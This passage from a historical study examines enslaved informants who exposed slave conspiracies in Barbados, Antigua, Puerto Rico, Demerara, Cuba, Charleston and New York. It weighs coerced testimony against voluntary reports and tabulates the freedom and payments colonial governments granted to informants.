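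The delays are believable, since England was at war with France and anyone in Bridgetown could see when troops were leaving. The six regiments are much harder to believe, because a starving man who had to confess to save his life had no reason to understate the plot. The historian Jason Sharples is wary of such details for another reason. In an extract from his book *The World That Fear Made*, printed by Princeton Alumni Weekly, he calls one seventeenth-century story about rebels setting fires around Bridgetown to lure out sleepy men a "pastiche of English and African ideas".

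Governor James Kendall took the plot seriously enough to change his war plans. He told London that "our most dangerous enemies are our black slaves" and that he would send fewer men against the French than he had intended. He had told the assembly of the plot on 10 October, according to the council minutes in British History Online. The title of Bohun's 1693 London broadside, *A brief, but most true relation*, dates the plot to 21 October. If that was the day planned for the rising, Kendall had at least eleven days' notice. On 27 October the assembly passed an act rewarding slaves who informed, which UNB Libraries has transcribed.

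The commissioners also found that the ringleaders were mostly overseers, craftsmen and domestic servants, men whom their masters favoured. If they were right, the leaders of the 1692 plot held the same kind of position as the trusted house servant who had exposed the plot of 1675.

### Antigua, 1736

Antigua had about 24,400 enslaved people and 3,800 whites in 1736, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Antigua's Disputed Slave Conspiracy of 1736*. Its planters had been nervous for years. In 1729 an informant had exposed a plot among people enslaved by Nathaniel Crump, a member of the legislature. The court burned three of them alive and warned that the plot went deeper than anyone yet imagined. An economic depression, a drought and an earthquake followed, and planters cut back on food. On the Danish island of St John, enslaved people had recently risen and held power for most of a year.

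The supposed leader of the 1736 plot in Antigua had arrived on the island from West Africa in 1704, aged ten. The planters called him Court, his African name was probably Kwaku Takyi, and Antiguans now honour him as Prince Klaas. His owner, Thomas Kerby, had made him head slave. According to the official account, Klaas and a man named Tomboy planned to smuggle a ten-gallon barrel of gunpowder into a ball in the capital, St John's, and blow up the island's leading planters. The explosion would signal people on the plantations to kill their masters and march on the town from four directions.

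The hosts postponed the ball, due on 11 October, by nearly three weeks. According to the court records, some people who knew of the plot began dropping hints in the meantime. When a constable tried to break up a crowd, one man told him that his own turn would come soon. Robert Arbuthnot, a justice of the peace, thought the "insolence" had become dangerous and began an inquiry. One enslaved man told him enough to begin making arrests.

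A white resident wrote to a friend in Boston on 18 October that the plot had come out "just before it came to a head" and that the attack had been set for the 30th. He added, in a letter transcribed by the Country Dance and Song Society, that the whites had been under arms for a fortnight. If he counted correctly, the alarm began about a week before the ball's original date. In that case, the official explanation that people talked because the ball was delayed works only if the hosts had postponed it well in advance.

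Arbuthnot found more witnesses once he had prisoners. His interrogators sometimes used torture, and 32 people confessed to some part in the scheme. The courts convicted 132 people. Executioners killed 88. They broke five on the wheel, including Klaas, hung six in irons until they died of hunger and thirst, and burned 77.

David Barry Gaspar, who has written more about the case than any other historian, thinks the plot was real and elaborate. Smithsonian magazine sets out his argument and those of his critics. Many witnesses described the plot, and Klaas and Tomboy eventually confessed. The official report held that Klaas's countrymen had secretly treated him as their king for many years, and Gaspar thinks his influence went further than the planters realised. A week before the planned rising, Klaas took part in a public ceremony in a pasture near the town. Gaspar says that an obeah-man, a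 spiritual practitioner, enthroned him there. The historian Michael Craton identifies the dance at the ceremony as one that an Ashanti king performed before his captains when he had decided on war. Many whites watched it and took it for entertainment.

Those who doubt the plot point out that Arbuthnot's searchers found neither the barrel of gunpowder nor any store of weapons. Kwasi Konadu thinks the dance was a familiar ceremony to acclaim a new leader and included no declaration of war. Sharples argues that the prisoners could easily compare notes about what Arbuthnot wanted to hear, and knew they could save themselves only by confessing and naming others. One witness, Langford's Billy, gave evidence against at least fourteen people and escaped with banishment. Four years later he was in a New York jail, suspected in another plot. He told a fellow prisoner that he "understood these affairs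 very well" and suggested suitable people to accuse.

Gaspar's case is strongest on Klaas's leadership. White people saw the ceremony, and even Konadu accepts that it honoured a chosen leader, so Klaas very probably headed some kind of organisation. Only confessions support the claims about gunpowder and a massacre, and planters who knew about the Gunpowder Plot of 1605 would have found such a story easy to believe. Both sides could be partly right if Klaas was planning something smaller.

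Like the Antigua plot, one reported on Nevis in 1725 may have been imaginary. *Reading the rebels*, a study of resistance in the British West Indies, considers it entirely possible that the Nevis plot existed only in slaveholders' fears or in the dreams of the people they enslaved.

### Puerto Rico, 1821, and Demerara, 1823

Enslaved people were a small minority in Spanish Puerto Rico. Marcos Xiorro, a man recently brought there from Africa, planned a revolt for 27 July 1821, during the festival of St James. His followers were to collect swords and cutlasses hidden in Miguel Figueres's cane fields, take the town of Bayamón, and go on to San Juan. Ambrosio, whom Figueres held in slavery, told Figueres about the plan. The colony offered freedom and money for such reports. The mayor of Bayamón mobilised 500 soldiers, and the authorities jailed 61 people and executed two of the leaders. They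 caught Xiorro on 14 August and tried him separately, but his fate is unknown.

The imbalance was far greater in Demerara and neighbouring Essequibo, both now part of Guyana, which together had about 77,000 enslaved people and about 5,000 free ones, roughly fifteen to one. In the summer of 1823 many of the enslaved believed that the king had granted them freedom or new rights and that the planters were hiding it. They were partly right. The British government had ordered limited reforms, including an end to the flogging of women, and the colonial government had been slow to announce them. The historian Emilia Viotti da Costa examines these hopes at length in *Crowns of Glory, Tears of Blood* (1994).

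Two of the leaders were Jack Gladstone, a cooper, and his father Quamina, a carpenter and a deacon in a mission chapel. The rising was to start on the evening of Monday 18 August, along the coast east of the capital, Georgetown. That morning a house servant named Joseph Packwood warned his owner, a planter named Simpson, who took the news to Governor John Murray in Georgetown. Murray rode out along the coast with a small party. Armed men met him on the road and demanded their rights, and he could not persuade them to go home.

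By the next morning the rising had spread across dozens of plantations. The rebels mostly locked white people in the stocks and took their guns, and killed very few of them. Troops and militia ended the revolt within days and killed well over a hundred people.

Packwood's warning alerted Murray before the rebels were close to Georgetown and gave him a few hours to call out soldiers. But he had no time to arrest enough people on enough estates to stop the rising from starting.

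### Cuba, 1843 to 1844

Free people outnumbered enslaved people in Cuba as a whole. The census of 1841 counted about 436,000 enslaved people, 418,000 whites and 153,000 free people of colour. But the enslaved were the majority on the sugar estates around Matanzas, east of Havana, and some of them had risen in March and again in November 1843.

In December of that year Polonia Gangá, an enslaved woman on the Santísima Trinidad estate, told its owner, Esteban Santa Cruz de Oviedo, that people there were planning to rise at Christmas. Slaveholders gave the label "Gangá" to captives from the region of present-day Sierra Leone and Liberia. The rising on the estate did not take place.

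The investigation soon went far beyond what one woman on one estate could have reported. Captain General Leopoldo O'Donnell, the Spanish governor, let a military commission work through the countryside in early 1844. Its interrogators tied suspects to ladders and whipped them until they confessed and named others, which is why Cubans called the affair La Escalera, "the ladder". Many died from the whipping before trial. The commission had 78 people executed and sent hundreds more to prison or into exile. In June a firing squad shot Plácido, a free man of colour and a well-known poet, as the supposed leader.

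Some Cubans concluded that O'Donnell's government had invented or exaggerated the conspiracy to crush the free people of colour and frighten whites who criticised the slave trade. The historian Robert Paquette disagreed, arguing in *Sugar Is Made with Blood* (1988) that there had been several overlapping conspiracies, with different aims, among enslaved people, free people of colour, white Cubans and British abolitionists. Aisha Finch's *Rethinking Slave Rebellion in Cuba* (2015) focused on enslaved people in the countryside and the networks they built for themselves, in which women played a large part.

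Polonia's report supports Paquette and Finch to a limited extent. She spoke before the mass whippings began, so the evidence for a plan on her estate does not depend on testimony from the ladder. The two revolts of 1843 also prove that people in the district were able and willing to rise. The evidence for a single island-wide conspiracy under a poet's command is weaker, because it comes largely from people whom the commission had tortured or threatened.

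### Who told, and how late

The table compares the cases. For Barbados and Antigua, the ratio is of enslaved people to white people, including white servants. For the other places, it is of enslaved people to all free people.

| Plot | Enslaved people per free person | First source of the news | Warning before the planned date | Did a revolt begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados 1675 | 1.6 to 2.3 | Anna, house servant | About two weeks | No |
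| Barbados 1692 | 3 to 4 | A captured man, for his life | Uncertain, perhaps eleven days or more | No |
| Antigua 1736 | 6.4 | Loose talk, then a man under questioning | Roughly two to four weeks | No |
| Puerto Rico 1821 | Far below 1 | Ambrosio, occupation unknown | Unknown | No |
| Demerara 1823 | About 15 | Joseph Packwood, house servant | Hours | Yes |
| Cuba 1843 | 0.8 | Polonia Gangá, on a sugar estate | At most a few weeks | Not on her estate |

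House servants gave two of the four voluntary warnings. They overheard more than most people, and they could reach an owner without going through an overseer or leaving the plantation. Anna, for example, only had to walk back to the house. Gratitude may have mattered too, but the only evidence of it in her case is a speech that an anonymous Englishman published.

But working close to owners did not make people loyal to them. The Barbados commissioners of 1692 listed domestic servants among the ringleaders, along with enslaved overseers, whom later planters usually called drivers. Klaas was a head slave. None of the known volunteers was a driver, although drivers had as much access to white people as anyone in the fields. Men who commanded others at work were useful to a plot, so organisers probably approached them early, and a man who had joined early risked his own life if he talked. With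 so few cases, this explanation is only a guess.

No wife or husband of a plotter appears among these informants either. The organisers of 1675 evidently saw a danger there, if the pamphleteer was right that they kept the secret from their wives. The plot still leaked, through a recruit who refused. Plotters could choose not to tell their wives, but they had to tell potential recruits something. In Charleston, the first report also came from a man the plotters had tried to recruit, Peter Prioleau, whom William Paul had approached.

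Planters occasionally heard of a plot from someone who was not enslaved. A letter in the Boston Chronicle reported that in 1768 a "poor white woman" on Montserrat discovered a plan to rise on the night of St Patrick's Day or the next, while the whites were at their balls. In Antigua the behaviour of a crowd first raised the alarm, but Arbuthnot still needed an enslaved man to tell him whom to arrest.

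The time available to investigate made a clearer difference to which plots became revolts than the ratio of enslaved to free people. Hall and Atkins had about two weeks to question one young man, arrest the people he named and let those prisoners name others, while Murray had less than a day. The ratio does not explain the outcomes. Antigua's planters were outnumbered six to one and stopped the plot there, if there was one, while Cuba had two revolts in 1843 with a free majority.

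Governor Monroe had no more warning than Murray did in Demerara, but the storm at Richmond gave him time to collect more reports and make arrests. No storm stopped the Demerara rising, so it may be the best indication of what would have happened around Richmond in clear weather. Monroe, however, had at least posted guards over the guns by nightfall.

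## How far testimony given under threat can be believed

Nobody doubts that Joseph Packwood told the truth in Demerara, because the rising he warned of began that evening. In Charleston in 1822, troops surrounded the town on the night Joe LaRoche had named, and nothing happened. The troops may have prevented a rising, or the warning may have been false. Where the authorities acted early, the main evidence for a plot is testimony, mostly from prisoners.

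Historians have argued most fiercely about the testimony from Charleston. In 1964 Richard Wade compared two slaves' confessions with the versions the court printed, found discrepancies, and concluded that the plot was probably never more than "loose talk". Other specialists rejected his argument, but in 2001 Michael Johnson's *Denmark Vesey and His Co-Conspirators* revived it with far more evidence.

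### The manuscript and the printed report

Johnson had agreed to review three new books about Denmark Vesey. In one, an edition of the trial record, he noticed a witness who seemed to be testifying on 21 June about six hangings that took place on 2 July. He went to the state archive to read the original, a clerk's fair copy that gives the witnesses' answers but not the questions. He then compared it with the *Official Report* that the presiding magistrates, Lionel Kennedy and Thomas Parker, published in October 1822. Nearly every historian of the case had relied on that report.

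Johnson found no record in the manuscript of the trial of Vesey that Kennedy and Parker described, with a lawyer, five prosecution witnesses and a unanimous verdict. For the sessions of 19 to 27 June, the clerk never used the word "trial" and recorded no verdicts, no sentences and nothing said by Vesey. Two of the five witnesses, William Paul and LaRoche, spoke on 19 and 20 June, before officers arrested Vesey on the 22nd. By Johnson's count, witnesses gave half of the printed testimony against Vesey when he could not have been present, some of it while he was waiting to hang or after he was dead.

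The gap in the manuscript is not conclusive by itself, because a clerk can leave things out. But Governor Bennett also complained that the court had condemned men who never saw or heard their accusers. When he asked the state's attorney general for an opinion, the attorney general replied that slaves had no right to an open court or to confront witnesses, because such protections were "intended for freemen only".

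The magistrates also made thousands of changes to the testimony, making it smoother and more damning. They left out the not-guilty pleas that 45 men entered in July, but mentioned the two guilty pleas. LaRoche had spoken of a rumour that "the Legislature" had freed the slaves. The magistrates changed this to "Congress", which shifted the blame from South Carolina's own politicians to antislavery speakers in the North, but they did not change his claim that men were planning to rise. Johnson's comparison proves that the magistrates misrepresented their procedure, but it is weaker evidence that they invented the plot.

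On 21 June 1822 William Johnson, a justice of the United States Supreme Court and brother-in-law of South Carolina's governor, published a letter in the *Charleston Courier* about an alarm in 1810 or 1811. Von Daacke reprints it in *Denmark Vesey*. The governor of North Carolina had sent a warning to the governor of Georgia, who passed it on to South Carolina, and the militia turned out. In Edgefield County a bored, half-drunk trumpeter blew his bugle, and cavalrymen nearby took it for the signal for a slave uprising. They whipped the only Black man they could find and sharpened a sabre beside him until he said that a man named Billy owned a horn. A court hanged Billy, even though the horn they found in his house was full of cobwebs.

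The Charleston magistrates took the letter as an accusation of perjury and murder, and answered it in the newspaper. They had arrested 31 people by 28 June. In July they arrested 82 more and, after the first six executions, hanged another 28 men. The timing fits Johnson's explanation, but prisoners were also naming more people in those weeks, which would have led to new arrests whether or not the judges felt insulted.

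### Three witnesses in July

Only 23 of the 131 people arrested testified against others. The clerk recorded no words from 24 of the 35 men who were hanged.

Three prisoners, Monday Gell, Perault Strohecker and Charles Drayton, supplied about three quarters of the July testimony from arrested witnesses. At least two of them testified in 38 trials, and the court convicted 35 of those defendants, or 92%. But the court convicted nearly every man it tried that month, whoever testified (44 of 49, or about 90%). The historian William Freehling had praised the same judges for acquitting almost half of their defendants, but that seems to be true only if the count includes everyone arrested, many of whom were never tried.

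The court did not need much evidence to sentence a man named Dublin Morris to death. Strohecker testified that Morris had spoken of being engaged to join the plot, and Drayton said only that Morris had once heard of it. The court later changed Morris's sentence to exile. It also exiled Gell, Strohecker and Drayton instead of hanging them. In general, the prisoners who admitted and accused the most lived, while those who admitted nothing died.

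### How the stories could come to match

William Paul described the plot only after a week alone in the workhouse, and he had spent nineteen days in custody by the time he testified in court. Johnson thinks Paul's jailers probably beat him, because owners sent slaves to the workhouse for beatings, but he cites no record of it. The committee members who questioned Paul from time to time knew Peter Prioleau's story from the start, and by 19 June they could also have known LaRoche's. They could have unintentionally revealed in their questions exactly what they wanted a frightened man to confirm.

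Drayton and Gell were both under sentence of death when Drayton, in terror, reproached Gell for getting him into such danger. Gell told him many others were involved. Drayton passed this on to officials, who put the two men in one cell to learn more. Gell later testified in 37 trials and Drayton in 36. When both accused the same man, Drayton may have been repeating what he had heard from Gell, though the court believed it had two witnesses. At one trial Drayton said Gell had told him "pretty much" what Gell had just told the court.

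Gell also changed his story. On 13 July, the day after he received a stay of execution, he said that he had kept no list and had heard nothing of Black people having weapons. On 15 July, at the trial of Tom Russell, a blacksmith, Strohecker said that Gell had kept a list of 42 names and had six pike heads in his shop, and Drayton said that Russell had made them. On 23 July, Gell recalled a list of about forty names and six pikes made by Russell.

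A man inventing evidence to stay alive would behave like this, but so would a guilty man who hid what he knew until others exposed it. If Gell and Drayton had agreed on a story in their cell, they coordinated it poorly, since Gell failed to support Drayton at Russell's trial. Physical evidence might have settled the question, but officials found no pikes, guns or lists. They did find twelve trimmed poles on a farm and some hidden slow match, a slow-burning cord for firing guns, which a Captain Black swore matched the cord in the arsenal.

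A detailed confession can still be false. Johnson compares the Charleston prisoners with Stephen Boorn, a white man in Vermont, whose neighbours urged him in 1819 to admit that he had murdered his brother-in-law. Boorn wrote out how he had killed the man, buried him, dug him up, buried him again under a stable that later burned, and thrown most of the charred bones into a river. A jury convicted him and his brother. Their lawyer then found the supposed victim working on a farm in New Jersey.

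Johnson thinks some of what the Charleston prisoners said was true. Men came to Gell's harness shop to hear the newspaper read and discussed, and 27 of the 35 who were hanged had talked with him there or elsewhere. In December 1821 the *Courier* reported that an act on "emancipation" would probably pass. The legislators were discussing whether to let owners free particular slaves, but a reader who did not know that could easily have thought the act would free all of them. Johnson argues that the court mistook angry talk about such news for a plan. Caesar Smith, one of the men it hanged, said in his defence that he had often discussed a rising but had never joined one.

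### Three replies

Johnson calls LaRoche and George Wilson "pet witnesses", because they could clear themselves by accusing others and the court never charged them. Spady replies that nobody had arrested or threatened either man when they came forward. The lawyer Governor Bennett hired for Rolla Bennett called four witnesses to attack LaRoche's credibility, but all four said they knew of no grudge between LaRoche and Rolla. LaRoche also admitted he had been tempted to join the plot, which he would hardly have invented to please the court. Rolla confessed before the court convicted him.

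Spady adds that the defence apparently chose not to cross-examine Wilson. This is weaker evidence, since the governor complained that the court kept the accused from confronting witnesses, and the lawyer may have had little chance to question him. LaRoche's account is much harder to dismiss than Wilson's, which was vague. Wilson testified that Rolla Bennett had never told him in express words that he would join a rising, but that "we seemed to understand each other".

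In *Jacobins of the Lowcountry*, Robert Paquette (2002) looked for evidence outside the court records and drew much of it from the letters of a churchwoman named Mary Beach. After his conviction, Rolla Bennett confessed to the Reverend Benjamin Palmer that he had been a leader of the plot. Palmer was stunned when officers arrested Billy, a slave he had helped to raise, but became "fully convinced" that Billy was guilty. When the planter Elias Horry asked his favourite coachman what he had intended, the coachman answered that he had meant to kill Horry and rip open his belly. Paquette found no clergyman or defence lawyer who disputed the court's main findings. Even the governor and Justice Johnson believed there had been some kind of plot, though they thought it smaller than the magistrates did.

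The two critics give the strongest evidence in this case, because they had every reason to deny the plot outright if they could. The confessions are less reliable, because condemned men could hope for a reprieve until the end, and a few received one. White people also had a motive to report confessions. Lockley found the same pattern at Camden in 1816, where the convicted men admitted everything according to four sources, but the trial record contains only pleas of not guilty. He notes that a confession eased any fear that the court had hanged an innocent man.

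The dispute continues. Paquette and Douglas Egerton later collected the documents in *The Denmark Vesey Affair* (University Press of Florida, 2017) and concluded that the plot was real and sophisticated. Macmillan's textbook extract *An Account of the Late Intended Insurrection, Charleston, South Carolina* leans towards Johnson's view and says that Vesey's only offence may have been to claim his rights as a free man.

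Lockley disputes that the judges acted in panic. They told the public that they had followed the example of Camden. An enslaved man had come forward unprompted there too, so Wilson's visit to his master looked familiar and therefore credible. But the judges did not follow Camden closely. The accused there had heard the testimony against them, and the town council had investigated before any trial began. Precedent may explain why the judges believed what they heard, but it does not make the prisoners' words more accurate. Lockley lists among the lessons of Camden the belief that officials could safely ignore claims of innocence made before conviction, which would have made it harder for the judges to notice a mistake.

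### If only the volunteers count

If everything that prisoners said in custody is excluded, the remaining evidence in the Charleston case is the reports from Prioleau, Wilson and LaRoche. They reported that Paul had tried to recruit one man for a rising that he said many people had joined, and that Rolla Bennett had tried to recruit a close friend for a rising on a particular Sunday and had warned another. Wilson and LaRoche apparently knew nothing of the earlier testimony, though they may have heard gossip about Paul's arrest.

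Vesey has almost no part in Spady's version. LaRoche mentioned him only under further questioning, and Rolla Bennett named him as a leader only after Bennett's own conviction, so Spady sets both statements aside. This version also leaves out Gell's list, the pikes, and a letter that Gell said Vesey had sent to Haiti. It leaves out most of the case against the 26 men whom the court tried and hanged in July, because arrested witnesses supplied 99% of that month's testimony from Black people who cooperated with the court.

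The volunteers could only repeat what recruiters had told them about the size of the plot. LaRoche and Wilson both spoke of 4,000 men from James Island, a number that Spady thinks recruiters used to give people courage. Jesse Blackwood's testimony made the preparations sound much feebler. He said Vesey gave him two dollars to hire a horse and call in men from a plantation he had never visited. Blackwood stayed in town and told Vesey that a patrol had turned him back. Some men were probably recruiting for a rising in Charleston, but nobody can now tell how many had agreed to it or whether Vesey led them.

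### New York, 1741

New York's prosecutors lacked a witness as good as LaRoche. In March and April 1741, thirteen fires broke out in the city, including one in the fort where the governor lived. Daniel Horsmanden, one of the judges, led the investigation and wrote a journal of the proceedings, now in print as Horsmanden (2021), *The New York Conspiracy in the Years 1741-2*. He was already pressing Mary Burton, a sixteen-year-old Irish indentured servant, to testify about stolen goods in the tavern of her master, John Hughson.

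Under pressure, Burton said that Black men and poor whites had met at the tavern and planned to burn the town. Horsmanden threatened to jail her unless she told him more, and she did. The authorities also offered rewards for information that convicted an arsonist: £100 to a white person, £45 to a free Black or Native American person, and £20 and freedom to a slave.

The court convicted two enslaved men, Cuffee and Quack, although their owners testified that they had been at home. Just before their execution, the two confessed and named dozens of others. At the height of the scare, officials had accused and jailed half of the city's enslaved men over sixteen. When Horsmanden began to suspect a Catholic priest, Burton said she remembered that a schoolteacher named John Ury had been one of the plotters, and the court hanged him too. In all, New York executed thirty Black men and four white people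 and banished more than seventy others.

The prosecutions stopped after Burton and other witnesses began to accuse wealthy New Yorkers and relatives of the judges. The next year the city paid Burton her £100, and she bought her way out of her indenture. Historians still disagree about whether there was a plot. Lockley notes that Charleston's magistrates cited New York, along with Antigua in 1736, as precedents for sitting in secret; they did not treat the New York case as a warning.

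### The standard plot

Sharples (2020), in *The world that fear made*, counts at least 96 times before 1790 that colonial officials investigated a supposed slave conspiracy. Many of the resulting confessions resemble one another. In these accounts, the plotters plan to set a fire to draw white people out, massacre the men, take their houses and wives, and wait for help from an invading army. An outsider directs them, either a Quaker or a Catholic in colonial times, and later a refugee from the Haitian Revolution or a northern abolitionist.

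In an interview with Lafuse, also titled *The World That Fear Made*, Sharples explained how these stories spread. White colonists read about Caribbean plots in newspapers and expected to hear of similar ones when they questioned prisoners, who learned what their questioners wanted. Langford's Billy, the Antigua witness who ended up in a New York jail, advised his cellmate Pedro to confess falsely and to describe a massacre at a decoy fire to "make the Judges believe him".

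Sharples thinks it is almost impossible to know whether any particular plot was real, but he suggests some tests. Historians should find out how the first report arose and whether it had independent sources, discount the parts of the confessions that fit the standard story, and compare the rest with what rebels did when they rose. Rebels usually tried to escape from a colony rather than conquer it, and they avoided pitched battles. In Demerara, they mostly locked white people in the stocks, which was very different from the murders described in the confessions.

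The Charleston testimony does fairly well on the first test, since Prioleau and LaRoche reached the authorities separately. It does badly on the second, because witnesses described fires, a massacre and an army from Haiti. But LaRoche, who came forward voluntarily, also said Rolla Bennett had promised that help would come from Haiti and Africa. Enslaved people had heard the same stories as their owners, and a recruiter could use them to make a rising sound possible. Setting fire to one end of a town before attacking the arsenal at the other was also a sensible plan for people without guns. A familiar detail is therefore weak evidence for or against the testimony.

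### Reports made to order

Slaveholding governments encouraged false reports of plots whenever they made someone's money, freedom or life depend on having something to tell. Governor Bennett wrote that Drayton based his hope of escape "on the number of convictions he could make". Officials were poor judges of such testimony because, once they had hanged men on a witness's word, they could not easily admit that the witness had lied.

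In July the Charleston court told Governor Bennett that it would be almost treachery to hang Gell, Drayton and another man, Harry Haig, because all three had talked in the expectation that they would live. The court also thought it "politic" for Black people to learn that their own leaders would betray them. That distrust would protect slaveholders whether or not the testimony was true.

Even if Johnson is right about the plot, these records show how much Charleston's whites depended on informants. They heard of the talk only because enslaved people repeated it to them. But the records cannot prove that the informants prevented a revolt, and some of the plots supposedly betrayed in Charleston, Antigua and New York may never have existed.

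Slaveholders could seldom check what an informant told them, because they could not listen to enslaved people's private talk. Moses Stuart, a biblical scholar from New England, visited Charleston in late July 1822 and asked a magistrate how Black people had taken the hangings. According to Stuart's later account, which Paquette quotes, the magistrate said that the best servants in the city were now coming forward to accuse themselves, including some who were as innocent "as the child unborn". He thought they wanted to die as martyrs, and he was finding it hard to tell the innocent from the guilty.

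## Laws and payments that rewarded informants

The Charleston prisoners testified to save their lives, but governments also gave freedom and money to informants who came forward voluntarily. Statutes and accounts record these rewards far more reliably than court records describe the plots. A reward shows that a legislature believed a report and wanted more like it, but not that the plot was real or that the informant had expected a reward.

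### Rome

The Roman historian Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), describes a slave plot of 419 BC that closely resembles the later American ones. The plotters meant to set fires around Rome and seize the Capitol while people were busy saving their houses. Two of them informed. They received their freedom and a treasury payment of 10,000 asses (units of bronze money), which Livy calls a large sum for the time. He was writing about four centuries later, so he or his sources may have borrowed the reward from later practice.

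He gives a fuller account of a plot in 198 BC. Rome was holding the children of leading Carthaginian families as hostages at Setia, a town to the south-east, and they had many slaves with them. These slaves joined others whom the townspeople had bought from the spoils of the war with Carthage. They planned to attack the people of Setia during the public games and then take two neighbouring towns. Before daylight, two slaves went to Lucius Cornelius Merula, the city praetor (a senior magistrate), and revealed the plot. He kept them under guard in his house while he summoned the senate, then marched on Setia with about 2,000 hastily armed men.

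The senate gave each of the two slaves 25,000 asses and freedom, and paid their owners out of the treasury. A free person who had helped received 100,000 asses. Soon afterwards Merula punished nearly 500 people for a further plot at Praeneste. An ancient summary, *Livy, Periochae 31-35*, puts the number killed in suppressing the conspiracy at 2,500.

### Promises in Barbados and the Danish islands

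Seventeen days after Governor Kendall told the Barbados assembly of the 1692 plot, the assembly passed an act promising freedom to future informants. The act is transcribed in *Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World*. To qualify, a slave who heard another speak words "tending to Mutiny, Insurrection, or Rebellion", or who knew of hidden powder or weapons, had to go at once to a justice of the peace. The informant did not have to tell his owner first. The justice called in a second justice, and together they arrested the accused, confronted him with his accuser and questioned them both. If the justices believed the charge, the governor appointed militia officers to try it.

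Under the act, an informant earned freedom only if the officers condemned the accused to death. The officers then valued both people. An earlier law capped the price of a condemned slave, but they had to value the informant at full worth, even if that exceeded the cap. Once the treasurer had paid the informant's owner that sum, the governor declared the informant free. The freed informant had to leave Barbados, and the treasurer paid for a passage to wherever he or she wished to go. Anyone who preferred to stay with a master or family remained a slave and received forty shillings. If the accusation failed, the justices or officers could punish the accuser in any way short of death or maiming.

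Under these terms, an informant had to repeat his story in front of the man he was accusing, before he knew whether anyone would believe it. If he succeeded, he had to choose between freedom and staying with everyone he knew. He also had an interest in seeing the other man condemned, because the act gave no reward for a report that ended in a lesser penalty.

On 5 September 1733, Philip Gardelin, governor of the Danish islands of St Thomas and St John, issued a code that offered informants cash and promised to keep their names secret. Anyone who knew of a plot and failed to report it would receive a brand on the forehead and a hundred lashes. A conspirator would lose a leg, unless the owner asked for 150 lashes and the loss of the ears instead. Officials were to proclaim the code to the beat of a drum three times a year.

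Eleven weeks later, early on 23 November, about a dozen enslaved men carried firewood up to the fort on St John. When the sentry opened the door, they pulled cane knives out of the wood and killed him, then killed all but one of the other soldiers. Three cannon shots signalled to people on the plantations to rise up. The news took Gardelin by surprise, so neither the bounty nor the brand had brought him a usable warning. The code was new, and conditions on St John were desperate after a drought, a hurricane and a plague of insects. Gardelin's penalties for running away, which included amputation and hanging, may also have convinced some people they had little to lose by fighting.

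### Rewards voted afterwards

Virginia's assembly usually set an informant's reward only after the person had informed. In 1663 an indentured servant named Berkenhead betrayed a plot by servants and slaves in Gloucester County. He received his freedom and 5,000 pounds of tobacco, according to Theobald's *Slave Conspiracies in Colonial Virginia*.

In 1710 a slave named Will revealed a plan to rise at Easter in and around Surry County, Virginia, and the colony executed two of the leaders. That October the assembly freed him "for a reward of his fidelity and for encouragement of such services". The act, reproduced in USGenWeb's *Laws of Virginia, October 1710*, let him live in Virginia for as long as he thought fit, which the Barbados act would not have allowed. His owner, Robert Ruffin, received £40 sterling from public funds. That year the colony was still offering a reward for Peter, a leader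 of an earlier plot, of £10 if he was captured alive and £5 if he was dead.

The act that freed Pharoah and Tom was passed on 14 January 1801, four and a half months after they told Mosby Sheppard about Gabriel's plot. It opens by stating that "sound policy dictates" offering rewards for essential services. The text, printed in Encyclopedia Virginia's *An ACT to purchase Pharoah and Tom* (2020), required the governor to buy Pharoah from Philip Sheppard and Tom from Elizabeth Sheppard, and to free them both. It set no price and provided no money for the two men.

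Billy King received much less for his part in Gabriel's capture. Virginia had offered a $300 reward, but by the usual account King got only $50, far too little to buy his freedom.

Jamaica's assembly voted rewards of this kind more often. *Rebellion/Conspiracy*, from Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World, lists six acts between 1744 and 1767 that freed particular slaves. The first freed and rewarded a man named Hector and paid his master Hector's value. Another, in 1760, freed several people for "faithful services in the late rebellion". The acts' titles seldom describe the services, so some of these people may have fought the rebels rather than informed on them.

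### South Carolina

The Charleston historian Nic Butler (2020) searched South Carolina's legislative journals for public manumissions, cases in which the government paid to free an enslaved person. He found seven occasions between 1708 and 1822, involving ten people. Only two of them, Peter Prioleau and George Wilson, revealed a plot. The others include a man named July, who fought the Stono rebels and killed one of them; Antigua, who spied on the British during the American Revolution; and Caesar, who disclosed a cure for rattlesnake bites.

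The list is incomplete, as Butler suspected. It omits Scipio, whom the state freed after the Camden plot of 1816, and Royal, whose reward came after the last case Butler found. It also omits Sampson, whom the legislature freed for another snakebite cure, according to South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Free persons of color*. Adding Scipio and Royal doubles the number of informants from two to four. A search of public journals is especially likely to miss someone like Scipio, because the state tried to hide what he had done.

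Governor David Williams told the legislature that no reward "short of his freedom" would be ample for Scipio. Lockley reports that the state paid James Chestnut $1,100 for Scipio and gave Scipio an annuity of $50 a year.

The legislature freed Peter and George in an act of 21 December 1822 and granted each man $50 a year for life. The act also rewarded William Pencil, the free man who had told Peter to go to his master, and a man named Scott. Histories usually say that Pencil received $1,000 and Scott $500. The act's title leaves a blank for Scott's first name and does not mention Joe LaRoche, although he had told the authorities far more than George Wilson had.

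In October 1823, Royal gave away the Santee swamp camp of Joe, a runaway who had led his band for four years. The militia shot Joe and three of his followers on the spot, and whites later killed or hanged most of the others. Eighty residents then asked the legislature to reward Royal, according to Digital Library on American Slavery's *Petition #11382410*. The abstract covers the petition's progress only as far as the claims committee. Digital Library on American Slavery's *Royal (#11382410)* dates the petition to 1824 and lists Royal as enslaved. According to Spady's research, the assembly freed him.

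Here are the rewards together. They include New York's 1741 offer and Virginia's bounty on Gabriel, which an informant could have known about in advance, like the offers in Barbados and the Danish islands.

| Place and date | Informant | What the informant received or could expect | What the owner received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 419 BC | Two slaves | Freedom and 10,000 asses | Not recorded |
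| Setia, 198 BC | Two slaves | Freedom and 25,000 asses each | Their price |
| Virginia, 1663 | Berkenhead, a servant | Freedom and 5,000 pounds of tobacco | Not recorded |
| Barbados, 1692 | Any slave whose report led to a death sentence | Freedom and passage off the island, or 40 shillings | Full value, if the informant took freedom |
| Virginia, 1710 | Will | Freedom, with the right to stay | £40 sterling |
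| Danish West Indies, 1733 | Anyone who revealed a plot | Cash and secrecy | Not recorded |
| New York, 1741 | Any slave who helped convict an arsonist | Freedom and £20 | £25 |
| Virginia, 1800 | Billy King | $50, from an offer of $300 | Not recorded |
| Virginia, 1801 | Pharoah and Tom | Freedom | A price the act left open |
| South Carolina, 1816 | Scipio | Secret freedom and $50 a year | $1,100 |
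| South Carolina, 1822 | Peter and George | Freedom and $50 a year each | A purchase price, amount not recorded here |
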